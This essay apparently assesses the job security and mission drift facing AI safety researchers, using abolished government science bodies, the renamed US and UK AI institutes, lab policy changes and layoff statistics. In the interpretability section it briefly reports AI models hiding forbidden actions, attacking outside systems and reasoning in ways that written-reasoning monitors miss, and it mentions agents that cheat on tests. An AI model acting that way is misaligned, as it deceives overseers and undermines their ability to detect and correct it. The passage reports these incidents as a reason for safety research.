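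Few people with political power defended the commission. A group of scientists condemned the decision the next day (Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Scientists condemn government over cuts to environmental watchdogs*, 2010), but Shrubsole wrote in *Sustainable development?* that the announcement came "to barely a whisper in the press". The Sunday Times columnist Charles Clover defended the commission, although he was usually glad to see such bodies go. He reports in *Burning this quango is an eco disaster* that Spelman got the commission's name wrong when she announced its end in Parliament.

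Abolishing the commission saved about £1 million a year. The commissioners worked part-time, so most lost an appointment rather than their main job. It is unclear what became of the secretariat.

The department's chief scientist, Robert Watson, argued at a farewell seminar that the Royal Society, the government's Foresight programme and others could take over some of the commission's tasks. They could probably produce reports of similar quality, but it was harder to replace a permanent group that usually chose its own subjects and published its findings before briefing ministers. A minister who dislikes a subject can choose not to ask an outside body to study it.

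Poor performance is not a convincing explanation for the commission's closure, because two official reviews had concluded that it was still useful. Clover did admit that some of its recent reports had seemed like "finding something to do", and a government does not have to keep a body for ever because it was important in 1983.

### The agency that survived by changing its work

Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research in 1989. It funded studies of which medical treatments work, and between 1992 and 1996 it published 19 guidelines for doctors and patients. One, in 1994, suggested that surgery had little role in treating most back pain. This angered back surgeons, who had powerful allies in Congress, and some members already disliked the agency because they associated it with President Clinton's failed health reforms (KevinMD, 2018).

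In 1995, the House voted to end the agency's funding, under the same new Republican majority that closed OTA. The agency's defenders argued that its research had found millions of dollars in potential savings for Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people. The Senate narrowly restored the funding, but with a cut that KevinMD puts at 21%. Managed Care (1999), a trade magazine, wrote that the budget fell by half. The smaller figure is more likely, because KevinMD appears to have taken it from a detailed history of the agency in the journal *Health Affairs*.

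The agency stopped writing guidelines in 1996 and instead gave evidence to medical societies and other groups, which could then write their own. Congress renewed the agency in 1999 with overwhelming support and a new mandate, according to *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003). Its new name, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), left out the word "policy". AHRQ reports that by 2002 it had a budget of about $299 million and 282 staff.

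This worked out well for most of the researchers, who could keep studying treatments under a less controversial name. It was worse for anyone who had joined to write guidelines. It was also worse for patients, because a surgeons' society has less reason than a government agency to publish advice against surgery.

The change did not protect the agency permanently. Between 2011 and 2015, three successive chairmen of the House subcommittee responsible for its budget supported abolishing it (Roll Call's *Eliminating Health Agency May Take Financial Toll*, 2015). Like OTA's critics, they argued that other agencies did the same work.

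The agency has lost an estimated 75% of its staff to dismissals and retirements during President Trump's second term (Mole, 2026, *“Sabotage”: Experts, Lawmakers Blast RFK Jr. For Destroying Healthcare Research*). Congress gave it $345 million for 2026, but by late July it had spent less than $15 million on grants and had not made a new one for over a year (Allen, 2026, *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency*). In July, it also stopped funding about 150 research awards.

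Most of the agency's staff left, even though Congress had created the agency by law and funded it. The agency still exists, so Lewis would not have counted it as ended. A closure rate like his can therefore understate the risk to jobs.

### How similar are the AI institutes?

The table compares the AI institutes with the older bodies. The last column lists organisations that could do at least some of each body's work, because critics of all three older bodies argued that other organisations could do the same work.

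| Body | Annual budget | Created by a statute? | Who else could do some of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | $21.3 million (1995) | Yes | Congress's auditors and researchers; National Academies |
| Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution | About £1 million (2008) | No | Royal Society; research councils; Foresight |
| Agency for Health Care Policy and Research | About $299 million (2002) | Yes | Other health agencies; medical societies |
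| US AI center | $10 million | No | National Security Agency; private testers |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £60 million | No | Intelligence agencies; private testers |

Closing the US center would save less than half of what Congress saved by closing OTA, even before adjusting for inflation. Such a small saving is a weak reason to close it, but abolishing the royal commission saved even less, at £1 million. The UK institute costs about 60 times as much as the commission did, so a minister looking for cuts could save more by closing the institute.

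Both AI institutes have already survived a change of government. In 2025 the US president was from a different party than the US institute's founder, and the president's party also controlled Congress. By Lewis's estimates, those two conditions together roughly triple the yearly risk of abolition. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, as Lau and colleagues reported, so divided government should roughly halve that risk from January 2027.

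The next dangerous period for the US center probably begins in January 2029, when a new president takes office. A Democrat could see it as Biden's creation and restore its old role, or see it as part of Trump's White House and replace it. The UK must hold its next general election by August 2029. It is encouraging that the UK institute survived the 2024 change of government, but the royal commission survived four changes of governing party and was abolished after the fifth.

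The AI institutes may have stronger supporters than OTA or the royal commission had. An AI company can benefit from letting an institute test its models before release, because government experts may find a weakness before criminals do. It may also prefer voluntary tests by an institute over a regulator that can block a release.

That support depends on what the institutes find. Back surgeons turned against the health agency after it published advice that threatened their income, and a lab might do the same if an institute publicly called the lab's new model too dangerous to sell. The US center has reportedly stopped publishing results on American models, which makes such a conflict less likely. But avoiding conflict this way, as the health agency did when it gave up its guidelines, can mean giving up work that some of the staff joined to do.

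The biggest difference between the AI institutes and the older bodies is that governments can use the institutes for security. OTA and the royal commission mainly wrote reports, and a politician could close either body without seeing immediate harm. An AI institute can tell a government whether a new Chinese model makes cyberattacks easier, and the government may need the answer within days.

However, a useful function can outlast the organisation that performs it. Trump ordered the National Security Agency and others to develop classified tests. If those tests work well, a future budget chairman could argue, much as Packard did about OTA, that the center has good people but another agency can do the same thing.

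The consequences for staff would depend on how the government moved the work. Suppose Priya tests whether AI models can help design a virus. If her whole team moves to a security agency, she could keep her job and her research question, as most National Biological Service staff probably did. But if she is not a US citizen, she may be unable to get a security clearance. If the agency uses its own staff instead, she could lose her job even if the government spends more on tests than before.

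### What the precedents cannot predict

These cases do not show how likely the AI institutes are to close, because two of the three bodies are well known largely for having been abolished, and science-advice bodies that quietly survived are left out. Lewis avoided this problem by starting from a full list of agencies, but he excluded research institutions, small offices and every agency outside the United States. His data therefore cover neither AI institute, and they end in 1997.

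It is also unclear whether the institutes will become less likely to be closed as they age. OTA was 23 years old when it closed, the royal commission was about 41, and the health agency was six when the House tried to close it. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians usually learn about an agency before they end it, because closure is costly and irreversible. If they are right, both institutes' three years of survival are only weak evidence that they will last.

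AI is changing much faster than petrol or back surgery did. A serious accident could lead a government to give its institute ten times the money, or to blame the institute for missing the danger and replace it. The older cases don't help much in judging which is more likely.

The abolished bodies are also a poor guide to how easily institute staff would find new jobs. An OTA analyst in 1996 had spent years learning to write balanced reports for Congress, and no other employer needed exactly that skill. A researcher who can test advanced AI models could apply to labs, nonprofits and private testing companies, so she might lose only a few months' pay if her institute closed. An administrator or policy adviser at the same institute would probably have fewer options.

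## What happens when the job survives but its purpose changes?

People in this position keep their salary and usually their colleagues, but their work may no longer serve the goal they joined for. They can leave, try to reverse the change, or adapt to it.

The US government's AI institute has changed its purpose more than the UK's, though both have dropped the word "safety" from their names. At OpenAI, an economist resigned after concluding that his team was becoming an advocacy group for the company. Anthropic's interpretability team also changed direction in 2026, but probably for good reasons.

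### Mission drift or a better method?

Mission drift is a change in what a job or organisation is for, whereas a change of method means the organisation has found a better way to get the same result.

An organisation has changed only its method if someone who cared solely about the original goal, and knew everything the organisation has learned since, would choose the new work. It has changed its goal if the new work makes sense only because it also brings in revenue or pleases a minister.

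Suppose a lab sets up a team to find out whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. At first, the team asks biologists to question the models. It then finds that a model's answers reveal little about what a beginner could do in a laboratory, so it runs experiments with volunteers, which changes its method but not its purpose. A year later, the team spends most of its time preparing documents that reassure drug companies about buying the model. It still needs biologists and still writes about biological weapons, but its purpose is now to help sell the model.

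A job can also lose its purpose even if the organisation's purpose stays the same. MIRI turned from mathematics to policy because its leaders thought research would take too long, which suggests that it changed its method rather than its purpose. A mathematician who had joined to work on the theory would still have lost her reason for being there.

### Four signs of a changing job

Employees can look for four signs that their work is changing:

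1. **The written remit changes.** A team's description or an institute's founding document lists different goals, or leaves out a risk it used to include.
2. **The reporting line changes.** The team's manager starts to answer to someone with different targets, such as an executive responsible for releasing products on time.
3. **The division of working time changes.** Someone who spent four days a week testing for dangerous abilities and one day answering customers' questions now spends two days on tests and three on customers.
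4. **The standard for good work changes.** Managers used to praise a report for finding a serious problem, but now they praise reports that cause no trouble.

Outsiders can often check the first two signs, but the last two reveal more about daily work. For example, Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a team that studies how the company's AI model Claude affects people and uses the findings to improve its products. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a team that studies the risks of AI models and also develops Claude's persona. Combining these kinds of work is reasonable because research on a model's behaviour should influence how the company trains it. But either team could move from mostly research to mostly product work and its description would still be accurate.

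All four signs can also appear when a change is justified, so they are only a reason to ask why the work has changed.

### What the institutes' new remits changed

In May 2024, NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* listed three goals for the US AI Safety Institute: to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support cooperation on safety. The institute described its subject broadly, as risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

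The institute's second remit, in June 2025, set out six duties and a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists all six duties. Some of them were new. The institute had to assess rival countries' AI systems, including for foreign influence and backdoors (hidden ways into a system), and help protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

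The third remit, published under the center's 2026 name, is almost a copy of the second. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that it refers to NIST staff in general, while the 2025 text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

The UK government said the AI Security Institute's original mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They also gave it a new team to study how criminals use AI.

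| Change of remit | Kept | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, June 2025 | Voluntary testing; guidelines; national security risks | Individual rights; the stated goal of advancing AI safety science | Rival countries' AI; foreign influence; opposition to some foreign regulation |
| US, autumn 2026 | All six duties from 2025 | Nothing important | Nothing important |
| UK, February 2025 | Testing; safety research; loss of control over AI | Bias | Crime, such as fraud and child sexual abuse |

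The word "demonstrable" may matter most to safety researchers. A tester can demonstrate today that a model helps people write malicious software, but demonstrating that a future model will escape human control is much harder. The words "such as" allow the US center to study that danger, but its staff would have to argue that it belongs in their remit. The UK institute, by contrast, lists alignment and control among its research subjects.

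Observers disagreed about how much the center's remit changed in 2025. Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission" in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Both are partly right, because the center kept its testing work but got a narrower list of risks and a duty to promote American interests.

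The names are poor evidence of drift. Five days before Lutnick's announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that still included "Safety". The third name followed a presidential order about wording across the government. An updated version of Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024) explains that NASA has been changing its wording too.

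### How much the institutes' work changed

The UK institute's work has changed less than its new name suggests. In its first year, according to its anniversary account, it measured models' dangerous abilities and studied how AI might harm society. Since the renaming, it has published a large study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, a subject well beyond security in the usual sense.

It has also kept measuring AI models' hacking abilities. In one study, it found that two leading open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

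The AI Security Institute still works on the broader problem of controlling AI. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI safety (AI Security Institute, 2026). It warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Someone who joined in 2023 to work on loss of control would probably still recognise the job.

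The UK institute's dependence on AI companies could still cause drift. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot legally force companies to share their models, and write that its access to unreleased models has been under threat. Suppose a lab hints that it will stop sharing models if the institute publishes a critical report. Managers might delay the report to protect future tests, and staff could learn to avoid findings that upset the lab. The standard for good work would then have changed without any change to the institute's remit.

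At the US center, the choice of models to test has changed more than the methods. In late 2024 the institute and its UK counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. By the second half of 2026 the center's published assessments were of Chinese models.

The reported orders to stop publishing came a year after the second remit and several months before the third, and did not coincide with either change of name. Both of those remits require the center to assess American as well as foreign systems. A job applicant who compared only the official texts would therefore have missed what may be the most important change to the work.

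Much of the center's technical work would still suit a safety researcher. According to NIST, the center's 2026 publications include guidance on the statistics of AI tests and a review of how organisations monitor AI systems after release. Its research blog has covered AI agents that cheat on tests.

The center has also taken on work to help people adopt AI. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST said one aim was to ensure that people adopt AI agents widely and with confidence. This can support safety, because companies may trust agents more if the agents are secure. But adoption and safety conflict when a test shows that an agent isn't ready. A researcher would learn more about the center's priorities from how it handled such a result than from the initiative's name.

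The consortium of outside organisations that works with NIST on AI is a stronger case of drift. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and gave it a new focus on measurement, innovation and adoption. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that the consortium's tasks now include promoting American AI technology. The National (2026) quotes NIST as saying the consortium would "continue some of its previous work", which implies that some of it would end. Promoting a country's products is a different goal from making them safe, so a member who joined only for safety would have good reason to reconsider.

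### Changed missions at AI companies

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) lists the six versions of the statement in OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 to 2024. In the first, OpenAI wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly. By 2018 it had dropped the promise of openness. In 2022 and 2023 its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

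In its filing for 2024, OpenAI cut its mission to one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. That sentence mentions neither safety nor freedom from financial pressure. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, argued that OpenAI's boards would be harder to hold accountable for safety if their missions did not mention it.

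OpenAI said its words and approach had changed to serve the same goal. Its 2018 charter gives this some support, because it already used almost the same sentence and discussed safety at length. For employees, the removal of the words about financial return may be the more useful warning. It came as OpenAI was restructuring so that investors could own ordinary shares, which gives managers a stronger reason to favour profitable work. But a mission statement is weak evidence about any particular job, and a researcher could have done the same experiments under all six versions.

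OpenAI's economic research team shows how a job can change without a new name or mission. WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that Tom Cunningham left the team in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research. In a parting message, he wrote that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. The article also cites four anonymous people who said the company had become more guarded about research on AI's possible harm to the economy.

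OpenAI told WIRED that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's research to cover AI's benefits and effects on society. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had argued internally that the company should lead responsibly and take some responsibility for outcomes. That could be a good reason to look for solutions to job losses as well as predict them, but it would be a poor reason to withhold an accurate prediction.

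Cunningham's complaint concerned the fourth sign, the standard for good work. The team's list of publications can't show whether he was right, because it leaves out papers that OpenAI discouraged or never approved. But at least one other member of the team also left, so he was probably not the only one concerned. Cunningham now works at METR, where he studies how to measure AI abilities, so he had to change both his employer and his subject.

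Anthropic changed a central safety promise in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it follows as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it could not make a more capable model safe enough. The new version removed the commitment to pause unilaterally and added regular public risk reports.

The policy change probably altered the purpose of some safety jobs at Anthropic, though it is unclear whose duties changed. Under the old policy, an employee who found that a model had crossed a danger threshold could expect work to stop until safeguards were ready. Under the new one, she might run the same tests, but her results could lead to a published report while training continued. Anthropic argued that pausing would do little good if less careful companies carried on. Even if that is true and only the company's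 method changed, people who joined because of the promise to pause lost something they had relied on.

### Anthropic's interpretability team

Anthropic's interpretability team used to work towards the single long-term goal of explaining a neural network completely, by breaking it into understandable parts and working out how they produce its behaviour. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had spent the past year moving towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

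One of Lindsey's reasons is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss bad behaviour. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity could help detect bad behaviour that the written reasoning doesn't show.

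Models have also begun to cause real incidents, such as attacking outside computer systems or trying to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Researchers have struggled to explain a model completely, but have had more success translating its internal activity into readable text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

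The team shows at least three of the four signs. It has a new written agenda, spends its time differently, and judges research partly by how soon it will be useful. There is no known change in its reporting line, the fourth sign. Someone relying only on these signs might conclude that the team had drifted.

But the change looks more like a sound choice of method. Researchers first studied models' internals to find out whether the models were safe, and someone who cared only about that would have good reason to work on hidden reasoning now. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress. Because two competing labs reached the same conclusion, a commercial decision at Anthropic is a less likely explanation. The two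 cases are not fully independent evidence, though, because the teams read each other's work and both employers sell AI models.

The strongest objection is that a complete explanation may be necessary even if it takes a long time. If future models can deceive the new monitors, safety researchers may wish Anthropic had continued its older programme. An 18-month horizon makes sense for someone who expects extremely dangerous systems within three years, but much less sense for someone who expects them in 20. Commercial pressure could also push the team further towards product work, because tools that reveal a dangerous plan can also help fix a chatbot's annoying habits.

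The next two years should provide better evidence of whether the team's work still serves its original purpose. If its findings sometimes delay a release or force Anthropic to retrain a model, it does. If most of the team's projects come from product managers, the work has probably drifted. In either case, a researcher who joined to explain neural networks completely may have good reason to leave, even if Anthropic has made the right decision.

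### Leaving or objecting

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied what people do when an organisation gets worse. They can leave ("exit") or try to change it from within ("voice"). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, so they may spend longer trying to improve the organisation.

Hirschman suggested that competition from lorries had made Nigeria's poorly performing railways worse. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railway no longer had to listen to them. The same can happen to a safety team. If the researchers most worried about a change resign first, managers hear fewer objections and can make the next change more easily. When OpenAI's safety staff left one at a time in 2024, those who stayed lost some of their most determined allies.

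An objection can also be more effective when the person making it could leave. A manager has more reason to listen to a researcher who could get another job next month and would be hard to replace. Someone on probation, or whose visa depends on the employer, has much less bargaining power. Ten people who object together have more than one person, because losing all of them could stop a project.

Hirschman also recognised that people cannot always escape a problem by leaving. A safety researcher who leaves a lab, for example, still has to live with the models it releases. This may be a reason for her to stay, or to resign and keep criticising the lab from outside, as far as her duty of confidentiality allows.

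### Arguments for staying

One argument for staying is that insiders have more influence because they see plans early, know which tests the company skipped, and can raise problems before they become harder to fix. But people often mistake access for influence. A researcher who has attended release meetings for a year has a good reason to stay if she can name two decisions that changed because of what she said. If she remembers only that everyone listened politely, she may have very little influence.

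People also stay because they fear a worse replacement. Say Hana's employer has filled most of her week with product work, but she still keeps two days for safety research. Her likely successor would keep only half a day, so by staying she adds one and a half days of safety research a week.

The two days a week she now spends on safety are therefore the wrong number to compare with another job. The same reasoning applies to the other job. A nonprofit might let her spend five days a week on safety, but if its second-choice candidate would do almost equally good work, moving there might add less than staying.

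The objection is that Hana is guessing about her successor. Her employer might take a year to replace her, or her resignation might persuade it to restore the old job. Almost anyone can also use this argument to justify almost any work, because they can always imagine someone worse doing it. The argument is most convincing when an employee still controls something important, such as whether a model passes a safety test, and weak when her manager sets every task and a successor would do the same things.

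### Arguments for leaving

Employees who stay may give their employer credibility it no longer deserves. A respected safety researcher's name can reassure regulators and attract younger researchers, even if the lab ignores her advice. If she leaves and explains why, she withdraws that support and warns others.

This applies mainly to well-known people. A junior engineer lends a lab little credibility, and the public may never notice if he resigns. If every credible person left, outside auditors would have fewer trustworthy people to deal with. A quiet resignation also does little to correct a misleading impression, since outsiders may assume the researcher found a better-paid job.

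The other argument is that people gradually get used to things they would once have refused to do. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy in the US government during the Vietnam War, wrote in a 1968 article for The Atlantic that officials with doubts kept quiet on one decision to have more influence over the next. He called this the "effectiveness trap". Their colleagues also learned to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections they expected and didn't have to act on. Hirschman used Thomson's account to explain why officials who opposed the war so rarely resigned.

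A safety researcher could fall into the same trap. She might accept a shortened test in March because she wants to save her objection for a more dangerous model. In September she still believes she will speak up when it matters, but the shortened test is now normal, and objecting to it would mean explaining why she accepted it before.

However, people sometimes change their minds at work because they have learned something, not because they gave in to pressure. A researcher may join a lab with a poor understanding of how it makes decisions, then discover that a rule she admired prevents very little harm. She should be able to say what evidence changed her mind. If nothing has changed except that she has worked there for three years, she has more reason to suspect that she has just got used to the lab's way of doing things.

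## Which kind of employer is least stable?

University researchers on fixed-term contracts and people who live on short grants probably run the highest risk of losing their jobs. But no kind of employer is least stable in every way, and the evidence is too thin for a full ranking. OpenAI has the best-documented cases of teams being disbanded, and the US government's institute has had the clearest change of purpose. Journalists watch both closely, though, so their troubles are easier to find than a small nonprofit's.

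### A hazard rate for OpenAI's safety teams

The hazard rate for OpenAI's safety teams is the number that ended divided by the total time they all existed.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about 10 months, and its Mission Alignment team about 16. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI creates new team to assess AI risks* (2023). If the Financial Times is right that Preparedness ended in late July 2026, it lasted 33 months. On those figures, the three teams lasted a combined 59 months, or 4.9 years, which gives a hazard rate of 3/4.9, or 0.61 endings per team per year.

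If the risk is constant, a team has a 46% chance of ending within a year, because its chance of surviving the year is e^−0.61 (e is about 2.718), or 54%. The chance of ending is lower than 61% because a team that ends in March cannot end again in June.

The end dates are slightly uncertain, but moving all three back a month changes the result by less than two percentage points. OpenAI said in May 2024 that the change to Superalignment had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) dates the end of Mission Alignment to a particular Wednesday in February, but its source, Platformer, wrote only that it had happened "in recent weeks".

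The dispute over whether Preparedness still exists affects the estimate much more. If the team still exists in December 2026, as OpenAI's denial implies, there have been two endings in 64 team-months, and the chance falls to 31%. The table shows that the choice of teams also matters.

| Teams included | Endings | Team-months | Chance that a team ends within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, Mission Alignment, Preparedness | 3 | 59 | 46% |
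| The same, if Preparedness still exists | 2 | 64 | 31% |
| All three endings, plus AGI Readiness if it lasted one year | 4 | 71 | 49% |
| All three endings, plus OpenAI's Safety Systems | 3 | 95 | 32% |
| All three endings, plus Safety Systems and one long-lived team each at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 3 | 263 | 13% |

AGI Readiness is missing from the first calculation because its start date is unclear. If it lasted three years instead of one, the figure in the third row would be 40%.

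### Why 46% is not the risk for the field

Three endings are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval for the 46% figure runs from about 12% to 83%. That interval is too narrow because it assumes the endings were independent, and all three happened at one company under the same chief executive, Sam Altman. If he likes to reorganise, the three endings are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

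The teams in the first row are also well known partly because they ended. The last row adds three teams that survived: Safety Systems (at least three years old), Anthropic's interpretability team (at least five) and Google DeepMind's technical safety team (at least nine). Adding them cuts the estimate from 46% to 13%. But 13% isn't right either, since these three teams were included because they lasted. A fair estimate would need every safety team that existed on some starting date, including ones outsiders have never heard of.

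The 46% figure is not the chance of losing a job, because none of these endings led to known layoffs. OpenAI's safety staff have instead lost jobs through individual dismissals, with six reported since April 2024, or a little over two a year. If OpenAI had 100 safety staff on average, that is about 2% of them a year. If it had only the 15 that McAleese counted in 2025, it is about 15%. His count was probably too low, so the true figure is likely to be closer to 2%, unless many dismissals went unreported.

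Different kinds of employer are also hard to compare because the closure rates cover different units. Lewis found that US government agencies ended at a rate of about 3.9% a year, which makes them look far safer than OpenAI's teams. But an agency is more like a whole company than a team of seven, and OpenAI as a company has not closed. A fair comparison would compare OpenAI's teams with teams inside agencies, which also form and disband.

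### US layoff rates by sector

Official statistics cover far more people, but they do not separate AI safety staff from other workers. The table combines annual averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey News Release* (2026) with newer figures from its *Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region*. Each rate is the layoffs and dismissals in a month as a share of jobs.

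| US sector | Closest AI safety employers | Monthly average, 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Software companies | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Professional and business services | Research companies, some research nonprofits | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Private education | Private universities | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| State and local government education | Public universities | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Federal government | The US institute | 0.3% | 0.2% |
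| All sectors | | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Over a full year, the 2025 rates add up to roughly 16 layoffs or dismissals per 100 jobs in the information sector, 8 in private education and 3 or 4 in the federal government. An individual's risk can be very different from the sector's rate. For example, professional and business services include temporary staffing agencies, whose short assignments raise the rate for the whole sector. A permanent research engineer in that sector probably faces a much lower risk.

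The table has no row for nonprofits because the bureau sorts private employers by industry, not ownership. This is a serious gap, since nonprofits are probably the largest employer in AI safety.

The information sector's layoff rate also fluctuates. It rose from 1.3% to 2.4% in the year to March 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website, but was back to 1.4% by July. Small monthly changes mean little. Between February and March 2026, a change in this sector had to reach 0.7 percentage points to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes*. The bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) reports that information layoffs then rose by 25,000 in October, from about 46,000 in September.

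An employer can shrink sharply while its layoff rate stays low. In 2025 the federal government went through one of its largest workforce cuts in decades, but its layoff rate was still 0.3% a month. There were about 624,000 departures from federal jobs that year, up from 383,000 in 2024, and layoffs and dismissals made up only about 26,000 of the increase. Nearly all the rest were resignations, retirements and other exits, many of them by people who had accepted a government offer of several months' pay to resign.

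### How long people stay at AI labs

Staff retention figures count everyone who leaves, whether they resigned or were dismissed. The best-known figures for AI labs come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through its own database. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the firm checked how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same lab two years later.

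| Company | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

The last column assumes that people left at a steady rate. By comparison, SignalFire (2026) reports that about 9% of engineers at 12 large technology companies leave each year, though it may have measured attrition differently.

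These figures fit the impression that OpenAI is less stable than Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but they cover all staff, of whom only a few per cent are safety researchers. SignalFire is an investor that uses its data to help the start-ups it funds, and outsiders cannot check that data. The figures are also old. People hired in 2022 joined much smaller companies, and SignalFire's 2026 report has no newer retention rates for the labs.

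High turnover can also mean that employees have good alternatives. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. An engineer who moves to a competitor for more money hasn't really suffered from instability, but these turnover figures count her the same way as if OpenAI had fired her.

In a newer analysis, Zeki Data, a UK company, tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Google DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, down from about 12 in spring 2023. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

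The ratio depends on hiring as much as on departures, so Google DeepMind's low ratio doesn't by itself show that its researchers are more likely to leave. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year. If one hires 200 people and the other hires 1,000, their ratios are 2 and 10, even though a researcher was equally likely to leave either lab.

Job tenure, the time people have spent with their current employer, has the same weakness. The median for US employees was 4.1 years in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2026* (2026). Two years earlier, it was 3.5 years in the private sector and 6.5 years in the federal government, according to the bureau's *Median tenure with current employer was 3.5 years in private sector* (2025).

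AI labs and institutes will look unstable by that standard however few people leave, because they are growing fast or are new. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year. At that pace, about 60% of the staff would have been there for less than a year even if nobody had ever left. Nobody can have worked at the UK or US institute for ten years, because both opened in 2023.

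Nolan's interviews help explain why people leave, which ratios and tenure can't measure. Current and former staff told her that Google DeepMind had moved from open-ended science towards improving and selling its Gemini models. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Google DeepMind had also made it harder to publish some research. These changes are mission drift for general AI researchers, but they may or may not have affected the safety teams. Better offers and shares in companies about to go public also drew people away, so drift explains only some of the departures.

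### The four kinds of employer compared

The table shows the main evidence for each kind of failure at each kind of employer. "Strong" means the events are well documented, not that they are common.

| Employer | Job loss | Team dissolution | Mission drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Six reported dismissals at OpenAI since 2024; no known layoffs when its teams ended. **Moderate** for OpenAI, weak elsewhere | Three endings at OpenAI and one disputed; no well-documented case at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. **Strong** that it happens, weak on how often | An economist's resignation at OpenAI; Anthropic's dropped promise to pause. **Moderate** |
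| Nonprofits | FTX's grantees lost promised income, but nobody seems to have counted the jobs. **Strong** on the cause, weak on how often | MIRI's agent foundations team. **Weak**: one clear case | MIRI's repeated changes of course; a narrower programme at the Center on Long-Term Risk. **Moderate** |
| Universities | Most UK research-only staff have fixed-term contracts; the US ended over 1,500 grants early in 2025. **Strong** for researchers in general, weak for AI safety | Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute. **Weak**: one clear case | Few known cases; professors largely choose their own subjects. **Weak** |
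| Governments | No known mass layoff of technical staff at the UK or US institute. **Moderate**, but only three years of history | Both institutes survived a change of government; little is public about their internal teams. **Weak** | A narrower US remit and reported orders to stop publishing; smaller changes in the UK. **Strong** for the US |

The type of contract seems to affect the risk of job loss more than the type of employer does. Permanent government posts and tenured professorships are probably the most secure jobs in the field, and posts that depend on a single grant are among the least secure.

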